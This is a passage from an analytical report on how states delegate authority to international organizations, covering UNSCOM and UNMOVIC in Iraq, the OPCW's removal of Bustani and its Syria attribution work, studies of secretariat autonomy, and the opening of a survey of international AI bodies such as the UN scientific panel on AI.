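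Member states missed their original deadline, the Assembly of May 2026, and agreed in July that they needed more talks (WHO, 2026). At the September round they were still negotiating basic terms. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that they discussed which pathogens to cover, what a country must do when it detects one, which laboratories and sequence databases should take part, and whom the system's advisory group should report to. They reached no consensus, though delegates thought their positions were getting closer.

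In November the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). After the next round, governments reaffirmed that they wanted the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). Meanwhile, the United States has sought access to pathogen samples through its own agreements with individual African governments, offering health aid in return. If the annex passes, 60 countries will still have to ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

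## Weapons inspectors in Iraq and Syria: when great powers disagree about the inspector

In April 1991, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which could inspect Iraq without its government's permission, whereas the WHO needs a government's permission to investigate an outbreak on its territory. Iraq had just lost the Gulf War, and the ceasefire terms required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had to find these weapons and oversee their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear program.

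UNSCOM's inspectors could enter any site without notice, fly over the country, take samples and copy documents. The chairman chose where to send them and reported to the Council. Few international bodies have had so much discretion. The Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus was chairman until 1997, when the Australian diplomat Richard Butler succeeded him. UNSCOM's mandate had no end date, so Council members who tired of it could not let it lapse, and the United States could veto any attempt to abolish it.

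### Borrowed staff and borrowed intelligence

UNSCOM had few resources of its own. Governments lent it most of its experts and kept paying their salaries, and it had no satellites or spy planes. According to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992), the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence such as a defector's tip or a satellite photo, and by the summer of 1992 they were running out of leads.

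Iraq often learned of inspections in advance and moved the evidence. To find out how Iraq knew, UNSCOM began listening to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units. Time reported that Scott Ritter, an American inspector and former Marine, persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply scanners for this. According to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in 1996 and 1997, and UNSCOM sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for interpretation.

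By the end of 1997 Butler and his colleagues thought the eavesdropping was becoming too dangerous for the inspectors, and in 1998 American agencies took it over. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes how the agencies gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the material on banned weapons and kept the rest. The rest was valuable because the units that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. Press reports in January 1999 said that it had helped the United States choose bombing targets in Iraq in December 1998.

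The Clinton administration confirmed that it had intercepted the radio traffic. It argued that UNSCOM had asked for the equipment, that UN resolutions called on governments to help with intelligence, and that Iraq was to blame for using the same units to guard its weapons and its leader.

That defense does not cover another operation, which the *Washington Post* revealed in March 1999. Three years earlier, American technicians had installed a system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. The newspaper's sources, unnamed American officials, said that the technicians had hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. According to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, this operation had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate, and UNSCOM did not know about it. Ekeus, Butler and UN Secretary-General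 Kofi Annan all denied any knowledge of it. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether UNSCOM had been kept in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

### Capture by one member

One member of a collective principal captures an agent when it uses the agent for its own ends without the group's consent. Hawkins and colleagues mention a complaint that some organizations become "double agents" and betray their original purpose to serve new masters. UNSCOM doesn't quite fit that description. Its leaders accepted American help because they wanted to find weapons, and if the *Post*'s report was right, they did not know what the camera system was doing. The Security Council as a whole got something it had not authorized, but not because UNSCOM's staff wanted that outcome.

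UNSCOM was open to capture because it needed help that only a few governments could supply. The United States could decide how much intelligence to hand over, and its technicians understood the equipment better than UNSCOM did. Butler could have refused the help, but he would have been less likely to find anything. Vest and Madsen (1999) report that France and Russia, which wanted to do business with Iraq, also used inspectors as spies. But they had less to offer UNSCOM, and so had less influence over it.

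The normal controls did little to prevent this. The chairman reported regularly to the Council, but he could not report an operation he did not know about. Members who suspected the United States could not rewrite UNSCOM's mandate, because the United States had a veto.

The timing suggests that the spying revelations were less decisive in ending UNSCOM than Vest and Madsen think. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, months before the main press reports. On December 15 Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing the inspectors. He then withdrew them for their safety, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and UNSCOM never resumed inspections.

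The revelations made it much harder to revive UNSCOM. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and it now had good evidence. Russia blamed Butler for opening the way to the air strikes, and UN officials told Inter Press Service that he was "not invited" when the Council's new panel on Iraqi disarmament presented its work. The United States also lost out. There were no inspectors in Iraq for almost four years, and the United States went to war in 2003 based on badly mistaken beliefs about what weapons Iraq had.

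### UNMOVIC's new contract

The panel, led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, reported in March 1999. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, and the panel unsurprisingly wanted inspections to continue, under a more intrusive system. But it wanted the inspectors to be UN employees wherever possible, and said that the relationship with intelligence agencies "should be one-way only", as the Acronym Institute reported. Governments could pass information to the inspectors but should expect none in return.

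The Council took another nine months to agree. The United States and Britain insisted that Iraq disarm fully before sanctions ended, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift them and rely on monitoring. On December 17, 1999, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted in favor, and China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained.

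The new body kept UNSCOM's rights of access, but its inspectors worked for the UN. According to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, the UN paid for the whole operation with Iraqi oil revenue, which it already controlled under its "oil-for-food" program. Oil money had also covered UNSCOM's running costs in its last years, so the bigger change was that governments no longer paid the inspectors' salaries. An inspector on a UN contract can still be loyal to their home government, but does not depend on it for a job.

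Members also tightened their supervision. Under UN Security Council Resolution 1284, the Secretary-General chose the chairman, but the Council had to approve the choice. Annan first proposed Ekeus. Russia, France and China objected, and the Council settled on Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA. A College of Commissioners, which included people from all five permanent Council members, advised Blix on important policy decisions and on his written reports. The Arms Control Association suggested at the time that the commissioners might act as go-betweens and settle disputes before they reached the Council.

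UN contracts made the staff more independent of individual governments, while the College, and the requirement that the Council approve the chairman, gave the rival governments more ways to watch him. Together, these changes made it harder for any one member to use the inspectors without the others noticing.

### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

The better contract was not enough to get inspectors into Iraq, which refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. Iraq agreed to admit the inspectors in September 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. In November the Security Council unanimously demanded full cooperation, and inspections resumed that month.

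UNMOVIC's teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which had not been inspected before, by the time they left in March 2003. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but they found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometers, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of the missiles under their supervision. In January Blix told the Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In March he said cooperation had improved and the remaining tasks would take months.

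Both reports caused annoyance, which is some evidence that Blix was not working for either side. In 2003, Council members did apply the pressure that Hawkins and colleagues describe, but it did not produce the result Washington wanted. Blix never said Iraq had the weapons, and postwar searches by American-led teams found no stockpiles.

UNMOVIC still depended on governments for leads and on the United States for U-2 flights, but governments had less reason to share what they knew because the inspectors gave them no intelligence in return. Blix later said that inspectors had found anything at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies had suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. In 2004 the CIA acknowledged that it had not told the inspectors about 21 of the 105 sites it had suspected most. The one-way rule may not have been why it withheld them, since agencies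 always worry about exposing their sources, but the inspectors had nothing to offer in exchange for better information.

The redesign largely solved the problem of capture but could not settle the disagreement over what to do with the findings. The United States and Britain sought a Council vote for war, failed to get the support they needed, and invaded anyway. Blix's inspectors could influence American policy only as long as the United States was willing to wait for them.

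### The removal of José Bustani

The year before the invasion, the United States had removed the head of another inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Every member has one vote in the OPCW's Conference. A 41-member Executive Council supervises day-to-day work, and a Director-General leads the secretariat.

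The first Director-General was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. In May 2000 the members reappointed him by acclamation, a year before his first term ended. On February 28, 2002, the American representative asked him to resign, and he refused. The United States accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale.

Bustani has said that the real reason for his removal was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the American case for war. US officials denied that this was their motive. The timing makes his account plausible but does not prove it, and the United States could have had both reasons. The OPCW later claimed that some members had already been unhappy with his management in 2000 and had kept him only because there was no other candidate. Bustani replied that they had a year to look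 for one then, and that they replaced him in two months in 2002.

The United States first brought a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against, and 18 abstained. The motion failed because the Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, for important decisions. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, which needs only two-thirds of the yes and no votes. On April 22 the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states taking part voted to remove him.

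An abstention had the effect of a no vote in the Executive Council but was not counted in the Conference. Governments that disliked the American campaign but did not want a quarrel with Washington could therefore abstain in the Conference, which let the campaign succeed. Bustani alleged that the United States had also threatened to withhold its dues if he stayed. The United States was one of the organization's biggest contributors, so even an implied threat would have worried other members.

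Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the dismissal was a political decision by its highest body. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It held that dismissing an official before the end of a fixed term was an administrative decision, even if the reasons were political.

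The judges called the stated reasons "extremely vague". They reasoned that if members could dismiss the head of an organization whenever they liked, its officials would be vulnerable to political pressure. Serious misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body, which Bustani never had. The judges set aside the decision and awarded him his lost salary up to May 2005, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs.

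Bustani had not asked for his job back, and his successor had been in office for a year. The ruling therefore awarded damages for the unlawful dismissal but did not undo it. The organization as a whole paid them, rather than the government that had led the campaign against him, and they were tiny compared with what a great power might pay to remove an official it considered an obstacle. Still, the judgment gave later Directors-General a legal argument that Bustani lacked, and members who want to remove one now know they need specific charges and a hearing.

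### The power to name attackers in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared its chemical weapons for destruction. Reports of attacks continued. An OPCW Fact-Finding Mission could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, set up a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed Syrian government forces for four attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Syria's ally, called the findings biased and vetoed renewing the investigation's mandate in late 2017. Unlike UNSCOM, the investigation needed a new vote to continue, so one veto could end it.

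Britain and its allies took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. They were also acting because Britain had accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. More than 64 governments supported their request for a special session, according to *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018). On June 27 the Conference adopted the British proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, after rejecting five amendments. Russia, China, India, Iran and South Africa were among those voting against.

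The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, required the secretariat to identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria. It covered attacks the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or would confirm, and cases the joint investigation had not reported on. Elsewhere, the Director-General can help identify attackers only if the country where the attack happened asks.

Russia argued that only the Security Council can take coercive measures against states and that attribution is part of that power. Other opponents said the Convention did not give the secretariat the task of attribution, so members would have to amend the Convention first. A single no vote can block an amendment, so this requirement would have given Russia the veto it lacked in the Conference. Supporters relied on the Conference's power to decide any question within the scope of the Convention. The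 opponents were right that the Convention never mentions attribution, but I find the supporters' argument stronger because the new investigators could only report facts, not punish anyone.

Having lost the vote, Russia and its allies tried to stop the money. In October 2018 the OPCW's budget, which included funds for the new work, failed in the Executive Council by one vote, although 27 members supported it and only five opposed it. The Conference passed it the following month. According to McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, members also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a working group to review the plans. The budget followed the same path as the motion against Bustani:

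| Decision | Body | For | Against | Abstained | Yes share of votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Bustani, March 2002 | Executive Council | 17 | 5 | 18 | 77% | failed |
| Remove Bustani, April 2002 | Conference | 48 | 7 | 43 | 87% | passed |
| Name attackers in Syria, June 2018 | Conference | 82 | 24 | 26 | 77% | passed |
| 2019 budget, October 2018 | Executive Council | 27 | 5 | 8 | 84% | failed |
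| 2019 budget, November 2018 | Conference | 99 | 27 | 18 | 79% | passed |

Every proposal won more than two-thirds of the votes cast. A great power can benefit from the Executive Council's stricter voting rule only if its opponents can't take the same question to the Conference.

In April 2018, two months before the vote, Dutch intelligence caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters preparing to hack into its networks. The Dutch expelled them, and the OPCW found no sign that they had obtained information.

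### What the investigators found

The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It could not compel anyone to cooperate, and the Syrian government would not let it into the country. It relied instead on witnesses, laboratory samples, satellite images, and information from governments and other organizations.

Its first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on Ltamenah in March 2017. Later reports blamed Syrian forces for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and on Douma, where 43 people died in April 2018. The fourth report, however, blamed the Islamic State group for a 2015 attack on Marea.

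Syria and Russia rejected the findings against the government. Syria said the first report relied on "fabricated allegations" from opposition areas, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Moscow, Damascus Reject OPCW Accusations on Chemical Weapons Attacks*. Two former OPCW inspectors had separately disputed the Fact-Finding Mission's conclusions on Douma. In October 2020 Russia invited Bustani to speak about the dispute at the Security Council, but Western members blocked him. By then Russia was presenting him as a victim of American pressure, and the governments that had removed him saw him as a Russian witness.

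Because the team relied on information from governments, it faced some of the same risks as UNSCOM. It tried to limit them by using several laboratories and experts from different countries, and by checking claims against independent sources. Its work needed much less secrecy than UNSCOM's interception of Iraqi radio traffic, and it published its reasoning for governments to examine. I have seen no evidence that one government controlled the team as the United States controlled part of UNSCOM's intelligence work.

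In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. No member had ever received such a penalty. Russia and China voted against it, and in the UN Security Council Russia could still veto sanctions or a referral to the International Criminal Court. The majority could give the secretariat a new power to investigate, but not a power to punish that the OPCW itself lacked.

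This may help explain why Russia stayed in the OPCW. The investigations embarrassed an ally but did little to constrain Russia directly. If it had left, the other members could have continued the investigations, and Russia would have lost its vote.

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024, and the new authorities let the team into the country. In its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the team concluded that a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring at least 35 people. Syria's new government has its own reasons to blame Assad, so its help does not settle every dispute about the earlier reports. Physical discoveries are harder to dismiss, such as the cache of chemical weapons, never declared by Assad's government, that the OPCW reported in May 2026, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*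 (2026).

In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Russia had no vote in that decision because it had lost its seat in November 2023, for the first time in the organization's history, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). In November 2026 it failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes, according to UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026). Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine probably explains these defeats better than the dispute over Syria does, since Russia had kept its seat for years after the 2018 vote.

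## What explains secretariat autonomy across many organizations

The organizations that political scientists study most are unusual. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks 2014) scored the formal rules of 72 organizations as of 2010 and found the IMF and the World Bank at one extreme. Comparing many organizations can show whether patterns from famous cases hold more widely, but it requires cruder measures.

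### Delegating to staff and pooling votes

Besides delegating to a secretariat, states can give up control by pooling authority, which means dropping their vetoes and accepting majority decisions of the members. The risk in pooling is being outvoted rather than agency slack.

Hooghe and Marks measured delegation by counting in how many of nine areas the secretariat can take the initiative, for instance by proposing policy or drafting the budget. They measured pooling by how final decisions are made in six areas, giving the most points where a majority can bind every member without ratification at home. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.02). The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, makes rules by majority vote, but its staff mostly provide secretarial support. In the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, the secretariat drafts legislation and can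 take member states to court, but each state has kept its veto.

Organizations with more members had more delegation and more pooling. Those with a broader range of tasks had more delegation but less pooling. The model predicts that staff can take the initiative in one or two of the nine areas in a single-task body such as the Universal Postal Union, and in four or five in a body with 20 policy fields, such as the West African bloc ECOWAS. The predicted number of areas in which members give up unanimity falls from three or four in the single-task body to one in the body with 20 fields. Hooghe and Marks reason that someone has to organize a crowded agenda, but that such an agenda also includes more issues on which being outvoted would hurt a government at home.

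Organizations with one dominant member delegated less, which roughly fits the claim by Hawkins and colleagues that powerful states delegate less when votes don't match power. However, this effect disappeared when Hooghe and Marks used the balance of power at each organization's founding. The theory also expects disagreement among members to reduce delegation, but Hooghe and Marks found no such effect. They measured disagreement by votes in the UN General Assembly and thought a proper test would need better data.

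The factors in the model, including size and scope, explain about two-thirds of the variation in pooling but only a quarter of the variation in delegation. Most of the difference between strong and weak secretariats therefore remains unexplained. No secretariat in the sample, however strong, takes the final decision on policy, the budget or appointments.

The sample mostly leaves out bodies with few or no permanent staff, so it misses many cases in which states chose to delegate almost nothing. Such cases are becoming more common. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) describes states turning to informal organizations partly because the design of these organizations limits how much authority anyone can delegate to them. The scores also cover a single year, but *Scale, Community and the Design of International Organisations* (Lenz 2018) reports that about four in five of 76 organizations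 changed their delegation, pooling or both between 1950 and 2010.

### When members punish their staff

We cannot tell from a secretariat's formal authority whether its staff misuse it. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) looks for slack in 16 UN bodies, using reports by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an independent watchdog. It counts the World Tourism Organization twice, before and after a reorganization, for a total of 17 cases.

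Because slack is hard to observe directly, they checked whether members had reacted by hiring an outside evaluator, setting up a monitoring committee, cutting the budget or reducing the staff. A case counted as slack if it showed two of these signs, or one that the inspectors stressed heavily.

Heldt and colleagues then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that searches for combinations of conditions that reliably accompany an outcome. They considered four conditions:

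- Staffing rules favor the organization, for example because it can hire and promote without interference from governments.
- Outsiders such as NGOs and companies have wide access.
- The mandate is vague.
- Internal departments have a lot of authority of their own, which makes it easier for the head to shift blame onto them.

Slack appeared where favorable staffing rules came with either wide outside access, as at the WHO, or a vague mandate and powerful departments, as at UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. These two combinations cover nine of the 11 cases of slack.

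The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is an exception. Its managers controlled hiring, but it showed little sign of slack. It had a precise mandate and relied heavily on short-term contracts. In one year it issued 6,477 of them, almost twice the number of its regular staff. Heldt and colleagues suggest that many people on these contracts did not stay long enough to absorb the secretariat's outlook.

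The weak point is the measure of slack, because it detects punishment rather than misconduct. It can count a budget cut made to save money as evidence of slack, and it misses slack that staff hide well. Some of the coding is also debatable. The International Labour Organization gets the top score for outside access because unions and employers help to run it, but they also vote on its budget and help choose its head, which makes them principals. The 17 cases covered only ten of the 16 possible combinations, so a few different codings could change the result.

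### Autonomy on paper and in practice

The FAO showed little slack, but it does not seem to have worked well. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall 2017) compared the performance of 53 organizations using assessments by the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments. The FAO ranked fifth from the bottom among the 50 that Britain or Australia had rated. The World Food Programme (WFP), which has a similar membership, mandate and staff size, ranked eighth from the top.

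Lall thinks governments are more likely than staff to divert an international organization from its purpose, the reverse of the usual worry. Governments set up an organization to pursue shared aims, but as circumstances change they start using it for national ones. Staff have more reason to stick to the original purpose, because their budgets and influence depend on being seen to achieve it. Lall therefore expects organizations to perform better when governments interfere less.

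To test this, Lall measured autonomy on paper, using charters and rules of procedure, and autonomy in practice, using financial accounts and a survey of the organizations' heads. Both measures covered whether staff propose policies, draft the budget and set the agenda, whether members decide by majority, and whether money comes from sources other than states. The correlation between the two was a modest 0.35. Greater autonomy in practice was associated with significantly better ratings from every government except Denmark, which had assessed only 17 of the organizations. Autonomy on paper did not significantly predict any government's ratings.

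The FAO's constitution tells its Director-General to propose policies and draft the budget, and lets members decide most questions by majority. In practice, committees of government delegates write the main proposals, and members almost always decide by consensus, so any of them can delay a decision. The WFP has similar rules, but its staff do write the plans. During the Cold War, the staff pushed through projects in Cuba and Vietnam despite opposition from the United States, the largest donor.

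Organizations had more autonomy in practice if they did technically complex work, which government delegates find hard to second-guess. Substantial partnerships with NGOs, businesses or other international bodies were also associated with more autonomy. Partners can lobby governments, publicize interference and provide money. The FAO had many partners, but Lall classed 58 percent of its partnerships as purely symbolic.

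Governments may give more freedom to organizations that already work well. Lall tried to rule this out by using only the differences in autonomy that technical complexity predicts. That works only if technical work does not also earn better ratings, and it might. For example, an organization that buys vaccines can show donors how many children it has immunized, while one that advises on farm policy has far fewer measurable results to show them.

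Lall's index also mixes freedom from individual governments with freedom from the membership as a whole. Majority voting protects an organization from a single government's veto, but it also lets the members as a group overrule the staff more easily, as the example of three states and one agent showed. So the results are better evidence against interference by individual governments than against control by the whole membership.

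Heldt and colleagues treat outside partners as a source of slack, while Lall treats them as a source of good performance. Both could be right, because outside allies can help staff resist governments whether the staff use their freedom well or badly. The WFP's example suggests that outside access need not create slack. The organization got the top score for access and a zero for slack, and its staffing rules favored governments.

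### When opponents get more discretion

In the basic model, states grant less discretion to an agent whose goals differ from their own. Johnson and Urpelainen challenge this in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012 manuscript, published as a journal article in 2014), which examines what happens when staff of existing organizations help states design a new one.

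By 1993 the WHO, the World Bank and four other agencies each had their own AIDS program. Donor governments were tired of the overlap and wanted one new body to take over. All six agencies opposed this because they would lose money and influence. The donors threatened to cut off funds, but the threat was not credible because they needed the agencies' knowledge and their contacts in affected countries. The donors eventually let the agencies design the new body, UNAIDS. The agencies gave themselves permanent seats on its board and reserved five more for civil society groups, which no UN body had done before.

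Johnson and Urpelainen argue that states give bureaucrats discretion over the design of a new organization because designing it takes expert work. Bureaucrats who expect to lose from the new organization can do the job badly, and states may not be able to do it any better alone. Discretion gives these bureaucrats a reason to do it well, because they can shape the new body to suit themselves.

A simple example shows why disagreement can then increase discretion. Suppose possible designs lie on a scale where the status quo is 0 and the states want 10. The project fails without the bureaucrats, who lose one unit for each point between the outcome and their own ideal, plus 6 units if they do the work.

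When the bureaucrats' ideal is 8, they lose 8 if the project fails. They also lose 8 if they help build the states' design, 2 from the design and 6 from the work, so they are just willing to help. When their ideal is 7, they lose 7 if the project fails but 3 + 6 = 9 if they build the states' design. They will work only if the states let them bring the design down to 8, which reduces their loss to 1 + 6 = 7. When their ideal is 6, the states have to accept 6. At 5 there is no deal, because the bureaucrats would lose more from the work than from failure even if they got exactly the design they wanted. So as the two sides move apart, the states concede nothing, then 2 points, then 4, and then the project collapses. If the work took no effort, the bureaucrats would build the states' design in all four cases.

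The result holds only if the bureaucrats want less change than the states do and the work is burdensome to them. Johnson and Urpelainen use two other cases to show what happens when one condition is missing. After the 1973 oil embargo, staff of the OECD, a club of industrialized countries, helped design the International Energy Agency. The new agency did not threaten their jobs, and they got wide discretion for the usual reason, which is that they broadly agreed with governments about it. In the Caribbean, UN environment officials wanted a more ambitious pollution program than the United States did. The Reagan administration cut their funding, and the 1983 agreement lacked the specific targets they had wanted.

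Johnson and Urpelainen also examined a random sample of 180 organizations. Staff from older organizations had helped to found nearly two-thirds of them. Of the 39 bodies that serve mainly as forums, states had designed 25 without such help, but they had done so for only nine of the 39 highly technical ones. This supports the idea that states turn to bureaucrats for expertise. However, bureaucrats had a substantial role in only eight of the 39 highly technical bodies, compared with 25 of the 102 ordinary ones. Bureaucrats seem to get into the talks because of their expertise, but it does not necessarily give them more freedom there. The data do not measure disagreement, so they cannot test the surprising part of the theory, for which the main evidence is the case of UNAIDS.

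The conflict with the standard prediction is therefore limited. In the basic model, an expert helps without any reward, and Johnson and Urpelainen show what changes if the expert needs one. If states can find another expert, or reward the bureaucrats in some other way, they have less need to offer discretion. The theory also concerns the design of a new organization, and states may grant less discretion over its daily operations. Even at UNAIDS, only the 22 government members of the board can vote.

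Knowing what states will tolerate also seems to help experts who design institutions. *Hidden figures* (De Silva and Holthoefer 2024) studied legal experts who drafted international criminal law proposals for the United Nations and the African Union. The more these experts knew about governments' preferences, the better they could advance their own preferences without provoking a rejection.

### Authority from expertise and culture

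All of these studies start from what states and staff want. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, ask where those wants come from. They build on the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that bureaucracies have power because people accept impersonal rules and expert knowledge as legitimate. If that is true of international secretariats, states are not the only source of their authority. Officials help decide who counts as a refugee or when a country's debt is sustainable, and governments then use those categories to form their own positions. This is a problem for principal-agent theory, which measures slack against what the principal wants, because the agent has helped shape those wants.

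Bureaucracies also develop cultures that states did not foresee when they delegated. *Rules for the World* (Barnett and Finnemore, 2004) attributes the UN secretariat's response to the genocide in Rwanda to a peacekeeping culture that prized consent and impartiality. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, reported an informant's warning of a plan to exterminate Tutsi and proposed to seize hidden weapons. Officials in New York refused because the raid would exceed the mission's mandate. When the killing began in April, the secretariat at first treated it as a civil war in which the UN should stay neutral. The staff's conduct is hard to call shirking or slippage, since they sincerely believed they were following the rules and had nothing to gain from the result.

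Principal-agent theorists can reply that the staff judged their principals correctly. Eighteen American soldiers had died in battle in Somalia in October 1993, and few governments wanted another dangerous mission. In April 1994 the Security Council voted to shrink the force in Rwanda. Officials who expect a refusal have good reason not to ask. Theorists can also treat culture as the source of the staff's preferences, as Cortell and Peterson do with the WHO's doctors, and then study control in the usual way. But if they work out those preferences only after seeing what the staff did, they can explain any behavior.

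A case in which controls changed but staff did not would help distinguish the two accounts. If staff mainly respond to incentives, their behavior should change soon after members alter the budget or the monitoring. If culture matters more, the old behavior should persist until people with different training replace the existing staff. The World Bank's environmental reforms cannot settle the question, because controls and staff changed together. The FAO's short contracts give the cultural account a little support, if Heldt and colleagues are right about why they mattered. The best evidence would be internal records showing that officials followed professional rules even though they knew most members wanted the opposite and could punish them.

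### Trustees

The political scientists Giandomenico Majone and Karen Alter argue that some bodies, such as international courts, are trustees rather than agents. States choose trustees for their professional reputation and let them use their own judgment. Trustees serve a beneficiary, such as the public, whose interests may differ from those of the governments that appointed them.

The best argument for this view is that a trustee who disagrees somewhat with a government can help it keep its promises. Suppose a government wants an outcome of 0 this year but knows it will be tempted to choose 5 next year. An obedient agent will then deliver 5. A trustee who always delivers 2 never gives the government exactly what it wants, but if loss is the squared distance from this year's goal, the trustee's outcome is a loss of 4 and the agent's is a loss of 25. Economists make the same case for independent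 central banks, since governments that promise low inflation are later tempted to break their word.

Principal-agent theorists answer that a trustee is simply an agent whose principals have deliberately made it hard to control, as Iran and the United States did with their claims tribunal. But states can change their minds, and as Lall points out, no higher authority can force them to keep a promise not to interfere. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, which heard appeals in trade disputes, looked like a clear example of a trustee. Heldt and colleagues describe how several US administrations blocked appointments to it, accusing it of making up its own rules. Since December 2019 it has had too few judges to hear new appeals.

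The blocked appointments show that trustees are vulnerable, but they are weaker evidence that states control them. Appointments needed consensus, so the United States could block them alone, even though most other members wanted to fill the vacancies. Blocking them also stopped the judges from working rather than getting them to rule differently.

Reappointment is a better test of whether judges act as agents or trustees. If they are agents, those who want another term should tend to favor the governments that can block them, especially near the end of their current term, while judges who cannot serve again should not. If they are trustees, the two groups should rule alike. Mohamed ElBaradei's reports on Iraq and Iran as head of the IAEA seem to fit the trustee account, since American opposition to his third term did not lead him to adjust his findings. But he may have guessed that the United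 States lacked the votes to remove him.

The two accounts can also apply to different parts of one organization. States want an inspectorate's technical findings to be independent so that others will believe them, but have no similar reason to let the same staff set the budget or decide on penalties.

### Four kinds of organization compared

The scores from Heldt and colleagues match part of the contrast between the IAEA and the WHO. On a scale from 0 to 1, the WHO gets 1 for staffing rules that favor the organization and 0.7 for slack, while the IAEA gets 0.3 for both. But the IAEA's slack score reflects a single budget cut, and slack is not the most common failure in either organization's history. In all four kinds of organization, government action or inaction contributes at least as much to the typical failure as disobedient staff do.

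| Kind of organization | Staff discretion | Main control | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis lender (IMF) | Wide over the terms of each loan | Weighted votes and informal pressure from large shareholders | Easier terms for borrowers that matter to powerful members |
| Nuclear inspectorate (IAEA) | Wide over what to investigate and report, none over penalties | Votes of the Board, and each state's control of access to its sites | Findings that bring no effective response |
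| Health agency (WHO) | Wide over alerts, narrow over spending | Earmarked money | Late or underfunded response to an outbreak |
| Weapons inspectorates (Iraq and Syria) | Very wide over inspections in Iraq, narrower in Syria | Mandate, choice of the head, and supply of intelligence | Capture by one member, or deadlock among great powers over the findings |

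## What states have given AI bodies so far

States have created several international bodies for AI, but none has powers like those of the IMF or the IAEA. A UN panel of experts writes an annual report, a new organization in Shanghai plans to spread AI skills and technology, and a network of national institutes tests models together. None of them can inspect a developer, order it to stop or punish a government. The bodies that leaders proposed in autumn 2026 would go well beyond all three.

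### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding declaration on digital technology, to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. They spent the first eight months of 2025 negotiating what the panel and the dialogue could do. The UN General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on August 26, 2025, according to its records.

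The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesize existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could therefore conclude that a certain kind of model is dangerous, but not that governments should ban it.

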